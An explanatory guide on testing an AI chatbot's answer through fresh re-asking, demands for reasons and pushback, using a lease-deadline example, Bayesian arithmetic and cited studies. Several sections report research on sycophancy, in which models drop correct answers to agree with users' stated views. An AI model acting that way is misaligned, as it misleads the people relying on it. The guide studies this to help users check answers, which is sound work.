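# How to test an AI's answer when you disagree with it: re-asking, demanding reasons and pushing back

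## What a test can show when you and an AI disagree

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that are trained on a very large body of writing and write text in reply to text. On many kinds of factual question, they now give the right answer more often than the person asking, but they still make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. A person who disagrees with an AI's answer can keep questioning the AI with little effort. Each question or challenge she uses to learn whether the answer is right is a *probe*. It is harder to know how much a probe's result should change her mind.

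For example, a tenant signs a lease on 1 December 2026. The lease lets her withdraw within 90 days, not counting the day of signing. She wants to know whether a letter delivered on 1 March 2027 would be in time. She adds 31 days for December, 31 for January and 28 for February, gets 90, and concludes that 28 February is the last day and the letter would be late. The AI's answer is that the letter would be in time.

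She can probe the answer in three ways. She can ask again by opening a new chat and repeating the question word for word, without mentioning either answer. She can ask for reasons, in this case a month-by-month count, and check them against a calendar. Or she can challenge the answer, by typing "Are you sure?" or by saying that by her count it is one day late, and see whether the AI sticks to its first answer. A message that disputes the AI's answer is called *pushback*.

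In this case the reasons settle the matter. The day of signing does not count, so December supplies 30 days, 28 February is day 89 and the letter arrives on day 90. On a question that no calendar can settle, she would have only the AI's behaviour under questioning to go on, such as the same answer five times, a fluent explanation or a firm "yes". These all feel like confirmation, but whether they are depends on how often the AI would respond the same way if it were wrong.

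### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model writes in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. One unusual pick can change the rest of the answer, so the same question can get different answers. Any single answer is therefore a *sample* from the range of answers the model could have given. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most probable piece, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often.

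Researchers who study pushback have to separate its effect from this randomness. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which compares how 14 models respond to users who disagree with them, used a low temperature of 0.2 and applied every challenge to one fixed first answer, so that random variation in the first answer could not be mistaken for an effect of the challenge. A user at home has no such control, so a second answer may differ from the first by chance alone.

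What the model works from is the text of the current conversation, along with any instructions that the operator has placed in front of it. Within a conversation, everything already written affects the next reply: the first answer, the tenant's doubt, her own count. In a *fresh conversation*, a new chat in which the model sees neither its earlier answer nor the user's view, none of that is present. (Some assistants save notes about a user, or search old chats, and insert what they find into new ones. With such a feature switched on, a new chat may not be fresh.)

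Developers also train their models toward the answers people prefer when comparing several. People often like agreement, so this training can reward it as well as accuracy. The result is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. If the AI changes its answer when the tenant pushes back, it may have found a mistake, or it may only be going along with her.

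### Peers, superiors and higher-order evidence

Philosophers who study disagreement distinguish two kinds of evidence. The calendar and the wording of the lease are *first-order evidence*, which bears directly on whether the letter is in time. The AI's contrary answer is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on how well the tenant has reasoned from the first-order evidence. It makes a mistake in that reasoning more likely without identifying one. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, treats taking into account one's own imperfect responses to evidence as part of being rational.

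How much allowance to make depends on who disagrees. *Disagreement* (Feldman and Warfield, 2010) describes a strict sense in which two people are *epistemic peers* if they share all their evidence and are equally good at interpreting it. No user and language model are peers in this sense, because the model was trained on far more text than she has read and lacks evidence she has, such as her lease. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) gives a definition that is easier to apply to an AI. You count someone as a peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. You count her as an *epistemic superior* if you think she would be more than 50% likely to be right if you disagreed. These definitions require only an estimate of who tends to be right when you disagree, not similar minds or shared evidence.

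The standard example of peer disagreement is a restaurant bill, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disagreement* (2018) retells from Christensen. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share. One gets $43, the other $45, and both are confident. On a *conciliatory* view, each should shift their opinion substantially toward the other's. The strongest version, the equal weight view, is that each should now think the two figures about equally likely.

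Elga uses a series of horse races to argue for equal weight. Suppose you and a friend judge many close finishes, and each time you disagree, you allow yourself 70% confidence in your own verdict. After enough races, you would be almost certain that you are the better judge, without having checked any results. Elga argues that this is absurd, so you were not justified in being 70% confident in the first place.

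Defenders of *steadfast* views reply that a person may sometimes keep her belief unchanged. Some appeal to a basic trust in one's own faculties. Others hold that whoever read the evidence correctly may go on believing what it supports, whatever anybody else concludes. Thomas Kelly once defended that second position but later moved to a middle one, the total evidence view. In a case he uses to support it, the evidence warrants only 30% confidence in a claim, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. Splitting the difference takes them to 80%, which Kelly thinks cannot be what they ought to believe, because the evidence they misread still counts. Justin (2025) defends the conciliatory view in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, noting that one critic has written its "obituary", but grants that philosophers have not settled whether higher-order evidence should change first-order beliefs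 at all.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers accept that a novice who learns that an expert disagrees with her should move at least somewhat towards the expert's view, which is a problem for anyone who justifies holding firm by appeal to self-trust. Whether she should defer completely is an open question. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the proposal that a user should replace her own reasons with the verdict of a reliable AI, because if the AI outperforms her, mixing in her own judgement can only make theаnswer less reliable on average. Lange rejects the proposal because the user may have relevant information that the AI lacks. On his account, she should withhold or revisit her deference when the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when a comparably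 reliable authority disagrees, or when she has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. The last condition applies, for example, to a tenant who left a clause of her lease out of her question.

### The odds before any probe

A disagreement carries some information before any questioning starts, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that on questions of this kind the AI is right 90% of the time and the user 70%, and that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Out of 100 such questions:

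| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63 | 27 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 3 |

With only two options, if you and the AI are both wrong, you chose the same answer, so the 3 cases in the last cell are agreements. That leaves 34 disagreements. The AI is right in 27 of them (79%) and the user in 7 (21%), so the starting odds are a little under 4 to 1 in the AI's favour.

The AI's accuracy falls from 90% overall to 79% when it and the user disagree, because disagreements leave out the 63 easy cases that both got right. The user's accuracy falls much further, from 70% to 21%. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, makes the same point about AI agents that check their own conclusions. A check that is reliable in general may not be as reliable when it conflicts with the conclusion, since the conflict selects which cases are counted. If the AI and the user were equally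 accurate, the odds that the AI is right would be 1 to 1, as the conciliatory view holds for the restaurant bill. If the AI were 90% accurate and the user 80%, the odds would be 18 to 8, or a 69% chance that the AI is right.

The assumption that the errors are independent is the weakest of these, since a question that is hard for a person is often hard for a model too. Shared errors make the AI more likely to be right when the two disagree. If 8 of the AI's 10 errors fall on questions that the user also gets wrong, she is right on only 2 of the questions it misses, and the odds in the AI's favour become 22 to 2 (92%). If their errors never coincide, the odds are 30 to 10 (75%), the lowest possible with these two accuracies.

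The accuracies have to fit the particular question, and a user rarely has a count to take them from. Elga adds that the user should also consider the circumstances of the disagreement. If you believed beforehand that a friend who cannot think straight in the heat would be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disputes, then 80% is the right figure when a dispute arises on a hot day. Similarly, if a friend says a share of a modest dinner is $280 and you get $28, you can conclude that she is probably wrong, provided you would have said in advance that an answer so absurd to you was probably her mistake. The disputed reasoning itself must not count, though. The tenant can count it against the AI that it never saw the lease, but not that it disagrees with her total of 90, because that total is what the disagreement has put in doubt.

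### Questioning a person and questioning an AI

The philosophers' cases usually end once the two parties have compared answers. You could keep questioning a human expert, but she would remember her first answer and want to be consistent with it. She might defend it out of pride, she would get tired, and she would probably charge for her time. If you pressed her a fifth time, she might agree just to end the conversation.

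Most of these obstacles don't apply to an AI. In a fresh conversation, it has no earlier answer to stay consistent with, and the hundredth request gets the same effort as the first. Lange lists freedom from fatigue and from social and economic pressure among the attractions of AI as an authority, but this only partly holds for language models. Training on people's preferences brings back a kind of social pressure, and Lange notes that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question can change with the order of the options.

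When a surveyor repeats her figure after a client has objected, her persistence is some evidence for the figure, because she puts her name behind it and will bear the consequences if it is wrong. An AI risks nothing in that conversation by repeating its answer, so its persistence doesn't provide the same evidence. Lange argues that AI systems also lack the hesitation and self-doubt that help to expose a failing human authority. Chat assistants do now write phrases such as "I'm not certain", which weakens his claim, but these phrases are generated like the rest of the answer, and the user still has to find out how reliably they accompany mistakes.

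Asking the same model again also tells you less than it may seem to. One argument for equal weight is that people who disagree are like two equally reliable thermometers, one showing 75 and the other 72, and it would be silly to favour a reading because it came from the one in your own hand. A second sample from the same model is more like a second reading from the same thermometer. It can show whether the answer is consistent, but not whether it is correct, so agreement among twenty samples is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty experts.

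Unlike a thermometer, an AI can be asked to explain its answer, so the comparison with instruments is limited. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that treating an AI as a scientific instrument need not rule out treating it as an expert. A user treats it as an instrument when she repeats her question and as an expert when she asks for reasons, which may give her first-order evidence that she can check herself. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, point out that the quality and variety of the reasons people give in a dispute provide evidence beyond the fact that they disagree.

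### The likelihood ratio

To know what a result is worth, the user needs two numbers: how often that result turns up when the AI is right, and how often it turns up when the AI is wrong. The first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 favours the AI's answer and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The rule for applying it is Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

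The prior odds are the odds before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Counting cases shows why the rule holds. Of the 34 disagreements, the AI is right in 27 and wrong in 7. Suppose a result appears in 60% of the cases where the AI is right and 20% of those where it is wrong (these rates, like the others below, are invented for the arithmetic). That is 16.2 of the 27 cases and 1.4 of the 7. Among disagreements with this result, the odds that the AI is right are 16.2 to 1.4, or 81 to 7, which is three times the prior odds of 27 to 7. The AI's chance of being right has risen from 79% to 92%.

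A result with a ratio of 1/3 changes the odds to 27 to 21, so the AI's answer is still more likely to be right, at 56%. For the two answers to become equally likely, a result has to be nearly four times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right. To raise the AI's probability to 95%, a result has to be about five times as likely when the AI is right as when it is wrong.

Now suppose the AI answers "Are you sure?" with a confident yes in 95% of cases where it is right and 95% of cases where it is wrong. The ratio of these two rates is 1, so the odds stay at 27 to 7. The tenant feels surer but has learned nothing. This is *false reassurance*, confidence gained from a probe whose result would have been about as likely if the answer had been wrong. Asking ten times does not help, because ten ratios of 1 multiply to 1.

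The same probe can be almost worthless with one result and informative with the other. In a variation on the example, the AI confidently says yes in 95% of cases when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. A confident yes then raises the chance that it is right only from 79% to 80%. But the AI gives up its answer in 5% of cases when it is right and 10% when it is wrong, so if it gives up, that chance falls from 79% to 66%.

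Agolli discusses an argument by the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio that bears on whether a user would do better to take the AI's side every time. If someone receives credible warnings about her reasoning and the warnings are usually right, she does better to give way to them all than to ignore them all. Giving way only to the accurate ones would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that people can normally do this, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they have failed to notice. Agolli replies that an agent that tells good warnings from bad ones only roughly may still do better than one that always gives way.

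Agolli is discussing artificial agents, but a probe may also do this sorting for a human user, because it gives her information that doesn't come from her own reasoning. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements. Suppose she instead pushes back, and returns to her own answer whenever the AI gives way. If the AI gives way in 60% of the cases where it is wrong and 10% of those where it is right, she is right in 28.5 of the 34 on average. If it gives way in 20% of the cases where it is right, she is right in only 25.8, fewer than if she had not pushed back. The AI's giving way is then still evidence against its answer, with a ratio of 1/3 (20% to 60%), but it is too weak to make her answer the more likely one.

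### When both may be wrong

The only possible answers are "in time" and "late", so any evidence against the AI's answer supports the tenant's. If she had asked for the date of the last day, both could have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students, Janice and Danny, who know that when they disagreed over homework problems in the past, Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny was right 40% of the time, and neither was right the other 20%. They are peers, and neither should think their own answer is more likely right than wrong.

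Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, a user is right 70% of the time, and two wrong answers always differ. The 3 questions per hundred that both get wrong now count as disagreements too. Of every 37 disagreements, the AI is right in 27 (73%), the user in 7 (19%) and neither in 3 (8%). Suppose a test then gives a result that is three times as likely when the AI is wrong, whether or not the user is right. Multiplying the last two counts by 3 changes the odds to 27, 21 and 9. The AI's answer is now more likely wrong than right, but at 47% it is still more likely to be right than the user's, at 37%.

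The third term, for neither answer being right, is larger on harder questions. If the AI is right half the time and the user 30% of the time, the starting terms are 35 for the AI, 15 for the user and 35 for neither. The same result changes them to 35, 45 and 105. The user's answer is now more likely to be right than the AI's, but its chance is only 24%.

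## Preparing a test that could count against either side

A result can raise the tenant's confidence in an answer only if some other result would have lowered it. In the earlier example, one result raised the AI's chance of being right from 79% to 92%. If that result does not appear, 10.8 of the 27 cases where the AI is right and 5.6 of the 7 where it is wrong remain, so the chance falls to 66%. The average of 92% and 66%, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is the original 79%. Someone who would count the AI's agreement in her own favour but ignore its disagreement has therefore misjudged at least one of them.

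It is easier to be fair to both outcomes before either has arrived, so most of the work comes before the first probe:

1. Write down your answer, your confidence in it as a percentage, and the AI's answer in its exact words. The tenant writes: "Late. Last day is 28 February. 80% sure."
2. Write a question that contains every fact the answer depends on and favours neither answer.
3. Open a fresh conversation, with any memory feature switched off.
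4. Leave out your view, the AI's earlier answer and any hint of a dispute.
5. Decide how many times you will ask.
6. Write down what you will do after each possible outcome, including the one you don't want. The tenant might write that if most of the new answers give 1 March, she will recount on a calendar before she trusts her own total again.

If the tenant finds at step 6 that she would do the same thing whatever came back, she can skip the test.

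### How a view gets into the question

The tenant's first draft might be: "I have 90 days from 1 December to withdraw, so a letter on 1 March is too late, right?" This states her conclusion and asks the AI to confirm it. It also leaves out the rule she overlooked, that the day of signing does not count. A neutral version would be: "A lease signed on 1 December 2026 lets the tenant withdraw within 90 days, not counting the day of signing. What is the last day on which a withdrawal letter can arrive?" Pasting in the clause itself would be even better, since a paraphrase may repeat her misreading.

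Leading questions can be subtle. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of the health questions people put to chatbots, gives the example of a patient who asks whether a particular drug will work for a condition, when the neutral question would be which drug is best for it.

The wording of a yes/no question can affect the answer even when the question states no view. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models and accepted only yes or no. The question asked about each option in turn. The models said yes 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the message first listed both names, and 71% to "Should I go with Luna?" These decisions have no right answer, so the figures show only that wording changes the reply, but that is still a good reason to ask for the date itself instead of a yes or no. The drawback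 of an open question is that both parties may turn out to be wrong. If the question has to offer two answers, it is better to name both, attribute neither to a person or source, and swap their order in half of the attempts.

Turning a claim into a question helps too. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions and reworded each as a set of statements making the same claim. They gave both forms to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two AI graders scored the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher than replies to the questions, which showed almost none of these faults.

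### How far a stated view moves the answer

On factual questions, researchers can count how often a model abandons a right answer when it is shown a wrong view. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) did this in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* with 56 open models, which anyone can run. Each question offered one true and one false answer, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the model favoured the true answer when asked neutrally. They then added a line to the same message and recorded how often the model switched to the false answer.

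| Line added to the question | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| User believes the false answer, very unsure | 17% |
| The same, at two levels of certainty in between | 24% and 34% |
| The same, very sure | 47% |
| Most people believe the false answer | 21% |
| A reward for giving the false answer | 33% |
| A random person vouches for the false answer | 46% |
| An expert vouches for the false answer | 55% |
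| User is a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor (no answer stated) | under 1% |

The last row suggests that a claim of expertise has little effect by itself. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) found a similar result in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, which tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions. Whether the user claimed to be an expert, an expert in something else or no expert at all, the effect of the user's stated view on accuracy varied by at most two percentage points. The wording "we think the answer is X" did the most harm, cutting average accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. So "I'm a property lawyer" may be fairly harmless, while "my lawyer says it's late" tells the AI that an expert favors one answer. Both can be left out without weakening the test.

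De Marez and colleagues describe a switch as a threshold being crossed. A model's margin for the truth is

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

and a stated view pushes S downwards. If the model gives the true answer a probability of 80% and the false one 20%, S is log 4, or about 1.4. A push of 1.0 leaves the true answer ahead, at 60%. A push of 1.5 puts the false one ahead. (The probabilities and pushes here are invented.) The same sentence can therefore be harmless on an easy question and decisive on a hard one. In Seo and colleagues' geography questions, a wrong view overturned 11% of right answers at the easiest level and 43% at the hardest. A user who wants to test an answer is often nearer the hard end, where her own opinion does the most harm to the test.

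The 56 models are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Among those trained to follow instructions, the larger ones switched less, but newer, larger models still have the problem. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one comparison, the user contradicted the model's answer and was right half the time. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%, and few users could guess which of the two their own model resembles.

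Even a tentative view can influence a model's answer. In De Marez and colleagues' results, models still lost 17% of their right answers when the user sounded very unsure. Parikh found that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 of 106 models. On questions about images, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-Mini gave in to 79% of plain statements but only 18% of statements of conviction. The effect of sounding sure seems to depend on the model and the task, so a user can't rely on any phrasing to keep her view from influencing the answer.

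A tendency to please the user is probably only part of why a bare opinion changes a model's answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that every base model they examined deferred to claims in the prompt, before any training towards the answers people prefer. Dropping an answer after the user objects was largely absent at that stage. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader would, and the user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. On their account, the model treats the user's assertion as information about the question and gives it too much weight.

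The tenant can estimate how strongly the AI's agreement supports her view once she has put that view in the message. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, averaged over nine topics, a wrong view turned 19.5% of right answers wrong, and a right view turned 52.8% of wrong answers right. At those rates, if she opened a new chat for each of the 34 disagreements and added "I think it's late", the AI would agree with her in 5.3 of the 27 cases where she is wrong and 3.7 of the 7 where she is right. Its agreement is some evidence for her, since it lowers the chance that the AI's first answer was right from 79% to 59%, but she is still more likely to be wrong than right.

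### Testing only the answers you dislike

A neutral question does not help if the user only asks it when she dislikes the first answer. If the tenant wants to leave the flat, "in time" is good news, and she may accept it without checking it. If the AI had said "late", she might have asked three more times.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied this habit in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). The research blog Decision Science News describes two of their experiments. In one, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering, and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Those who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. In the other, people put saliva on a test strip that would supposedly reveal a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed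 colour, and people told that a change meant good health waited longer before accepting the result than people told that it meant the deficiency.

Waiting longer can be reasonable. In a review of research on motivated reasoning, Kunda (1990) distinguishes the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion, and notes that people who want to be accurate also put in more effort and process information more deeply. The problem in Ditto and Lopez's experiments is that people's effort depended on which conclusion the evidence seemed to favor.

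Checking disagreements first makes sense, because in the earlier count of 100 questions the AI is wrong in 7 of the 34 disagreements and in only 3 of the 66 agreements. But if 8 of its 10 errors fall on questions the user also gets wrong, a user who tests only disagreements never checks those 8. When a lot is at stake, an answer she agrees with is also worth testing, with the same wording and the same number of attempts.

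She also can't count on correcting for her own slant afterwards. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that people's prior beliefs shape the terms they search for, and that the narrow results then limit how far they revise those beliefs. Prompting people to allow for this had limited effect, but a search engine and a chatbot that they designed to give broader results did encourage people to update. The equivalent when questioning an AI is to ask a question that leaves room for both answers from the start.

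### Asking until the AI agrees

The saliva strip never changed, however long people waited. An AI's answer may well change from one sample to the next. Suppose the model contradicts the tenant in 80% of samples and each sample is independent of the rest, which requires a fresh conversation every time. The chance that five samples in a row all contradict her is 0.8^5, or 33%. The chance of at least one agreement is

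1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67

If a model disagrees with a user in four out of five answers and she keeps re-asking until it agrees, she has a two in three chance of getting an agreement within five attempts, an 89% chance within ten and a 96% chance within fourteen.

The AI's agreement with her is weaker evidence if it came from one of several attempts. Suppose the 80% figure applies when the AI's first answer was right, and that new samples contradict her only 60% of the time (an invented figure) when it was wrong. If she asks exactly once and the AI agrees with her, the likelihood ratio is 20% to 40%, or 1/2, and the chance that its first answer was right falls from 79% to 66%. If she reports only that it agreed at least once in five attempts, the ratio is 67% to 92%, and the chance falls only to 74%. With ten attempts, it falls only to 78%.

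Stopping early does no harm in itself if she counts every attempt. Suppose the AI contradicts her three times and agrees on the fourth, and she stops there. That sequence has a probability of 0.8³ × 0.2, or 10.2%, if the first answer was right, and 0.6³ × 0.4, or 8.6%, if it was wrong. The full record therefore counts slightly against her, even though it ended in agreement, and raises the chance that the AI's first answer was right to 82%. Fixing the number of attempts beforehand still helps in practice, because once a welcome answer has arrived, it is easy to dismiss the three unwelcome ones as bad phrasing or a glitch.

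### When the conversation already contains your view

Disagreement often comes up late, after the user has spent an hour explaining what she thinks. By then, the text the model works from is full of her view. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared wrong opinions stated once with wrong opinions stated over several rounds, using exam questions that three models could demonstrably answer. The repeated opinions overturned more right answers in all three. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026), a notice from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, likewise warns that the context of a long conversation can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoints, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

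Asking the AI to set her opinion aside is a weak remedy. Dubois and colleagues compared three ways of handling a user's statement. Untreated statements scored 1.13 on their fitted scale, where lower is better. Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered the score to 0.51. Having the model rewrite the statement as a question and then answer it in the same context lowered it to 0.16, and having one model rewrite the statement and pass only the question to another lowered it to −0.55. Their topics were debatable ones, so the effects may differ in size for a question about dates, but the ranking suggests that it is better to move the question out of the old conversation.

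The tenant should copy the lease clause and the dates of signing and delivery into a new chat. She should leave out her count, the AI's answer and any summary the AI wrote, because a summary may present her conclusion as an established fact. If she lets the AI in the old chat draft the neutral question, she should check it for traces of the argument before using it.

A long conversation may also contain relevant facts that don't get carried over to the new chat. If the new chat gives a different answer, the cause may be either the missing opinion or a missing fact. She can check which by finding the missing fact, adding it to the neutral question without comment, and asking again in another new chat.

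## Asking the same question again in fresh conversations

After writing a neutral question and deciding to ask it ten times, the tenant pastes it into a fresh conversation each time and notes the answer. Seven answers give 1 March, two give 28 February and one gives 2 March. How far this split should move the 79% chance that the AI's first answer was right depends on how often a model produces a similar split when its most common answer is wrong, which several researchers have measured.

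### Collecting and grouping the answers

Every attempt should use the same wording, model and settings, because changing any of them partway through combines two different splits of answers. It helps to ask for the final answer on a separate line, after any working. The count excludes the AI's original answer, because the starting odds of 27 to 7 already include it. Attempts that end in a refusal or "it depends" count as a separate group.

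Answers in different words often mean the same thing. Researchers who automate the grouping of answers by meaning use a rule that a person can also apply by eye. As *HalluScan* (2026) states it, two answers belong together if each entails the other. "1 March" and "the first day of March" belong together. "The last day is 1 March" and "a letter on 1 March is in time" don't, because the second would also be true if the last day were 2 March. The tenant therefore has to decide what she is counting. Her answers split 7-2-1 by date but 8-2 by whether her letter is in time, since a last day of 2 March would also make it timely.

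The share of samples that give the most frequent answer is the model's *self-consistency* on the question, here 70% by date. *Semantic entropy* also takes the smaller groups into account. If p is the share of samples in a group, then

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the groups and ln is the natural logarithm. For the 7-2-1 split, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so H is 0.80. Ten identical answers give 0 and ten different ones give 2.30. A 7-3 split gives 0.61 and a 7-1-1-1 split 0.94, although self-consistency is 70% in both.

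*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) traces semantic entropy to Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues. According to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), the measure is meant to detect confabulation, where a model makes something up, and high entropy is a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. Entropy may miss a mistake that the model has firmly learned.

Someone sorting ten answers by hand doesn't need the formula. A tally such as "seven for 1 March, two for 28 February, one for 2 March" contains all the information used to calculate H, and it also shows what the other answers were. An alternative answer that recurs is worth checking, because it may come from a different reading of the clause.

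### How many samples to draw

Suppose all ten samples had agreed. If the model gives its main answer with probability q, ten in a row have probability q^10, which falls to 5% when q is 0.74. Ten out of ten therefore rules out, at the one-sided 95% level, only a minority share above 26%. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

| Samples, all agreeing | Largest minority share still possible |
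|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

A mixed result is even less precise. If seven out of ten conversations give the same answer, the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, using the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval.

Five to ten samples are probably enough for most questions that a person tests by hand. Going from ten to fifty shows more reliably which answer the model tends to give, but that answer may still be wrong, however many samples are taken. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed. The rule used about 20 samples on average instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong equally often.

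### Why ten samples are not ten witnesses

Suppose ten experts each get 70% of two-answer questions right and make independent errors. If all ten give the same answer, the likelihood ratio in its favor is (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800, which is enough to overcome almost any doubt. Ten matching samples from one model are weaker evidence, because their errors come from the same training data, learned shortcuts and misconceptions.

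Suppose a model treats "90 days" as "three months". For a lease signed on 1 December 2026, it answers 1 March, which is right because February is short. For a lease signed on 1 July, it answers 1 October, but the 90th day is 29 September. The ten samples would agree in both cases, so their agreement wouldn't show which answer was right.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, poses each question with two different sets of documents, which gives some idea of how often errors repeat. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right. For Gemini the figure was 10.7. The paper concludes that the great majority of errors come from false beliefs and few from chance. That slightly overstates the evidence, since a model that guesses on hard questions and never errs on easy ones would also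 produce a high ratio. Either way, the second answer is far from independent of the first.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer at temperature zero, then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing as it, they called it a *self-consistent error*, which is the worst case for re-asking. They called any other wrong first answer an inconsistent error.

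They counted both kinds of error in nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So self-consistent errors make up a larger share of a larger model's errors, and asking again catches a smaller share.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether semantic entropy can pick out the errors. They used a score called AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost by definition, since an answer that never varies has an entropy of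 zero and a right answer can't have less. Having the model judge whether its own answer is true worked somewhat better on these errors, scoring between 0.53 and 0.75.

### From agreement to a likelihood ratio

How far you can trust agreement depends on how common such errors are among all the answers a model gives. Ding collected data on this from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. They drew 50 samples per question, at temperature 1.0, from three OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-4.1-mini and the largest, gpt-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In total, the participants collected 265,000 samples.

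Ding compared the self-consistency on each question with whether the majority answer was correct. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that more agreement always went with more correctness. It was lowest for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, where 89% of the model's samples agreed on average but the majority answer was right on only 48% of the questions. On the same questions, gpt-4.1-mini's samples agreed less, at 82%, but its majority answer was right slightly more often, at 52%.

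These figures contain a likelihood ratio. Take 100 GPQA questions put to gpt-4.1. The majority answer is right on 48 and wrong on 52. At least 80% of the samples agree on 77 of the questions, and 48% of those majority answers are wrong, which makes 40 right and 37 wrong. High agreement therefore turns up in 40 of the 48 right cases (83%) and 37 of the 52 wrong ones (71%), a ratio of 1.2. Lower agreement turns up in the remaining 8 right cases (17%) and 15 wrong ones (29%), a ratio of 0.6. The same steps for the other models give:

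| Model and prompt (GPQA) | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those | Ratio, at least 80% | Ratio, below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, direct answer | 59% | 39% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, step by step | 59% | 28% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

With the ratios in the last row, the chance that the AI's first answer to the tenant is right would rise from 79% to 82% if nearly all her samples agreed with it. If the samples were split but the first answer was still the most common, the chance would fall to 69%. With the ratios for step-by-step reasoning, the two figures would be 88% and 63%. In every row, low agreement moves the odds further than high agreement does, because models usually repeat their answers, right or wrong.

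Her own split shows how rough the 80% line is. Grouped by date, her answers split at 70%, below the line, but grouped by verdict they just reach it. A single answer or the choice of grouping can decide which ratio applies, so a split this close to the line is best read as falling somewhere between the two ratios.

The two rows for gpt-4.1-mini suggest that it helps to ask for the working in each attempt. Step-by-step prompts raised the share of correct samples on GPQA by nearly 7 percentage points. But Ding considers agreement only marginally better at predicting correctness with these prompts, so the better ratios in the step-by-step row may be partly luck.

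The results also call for caution because the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding reran the comparison of gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini on 48 questions, using fixed versions from April 2025, and gpt-4.1 was again more consistent but no more accurate. A few GPQA questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make some confident "errors" correct. However, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions for every participant who asked, so those mistakes were not due to one person's prompt.

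### Agreement on a letter

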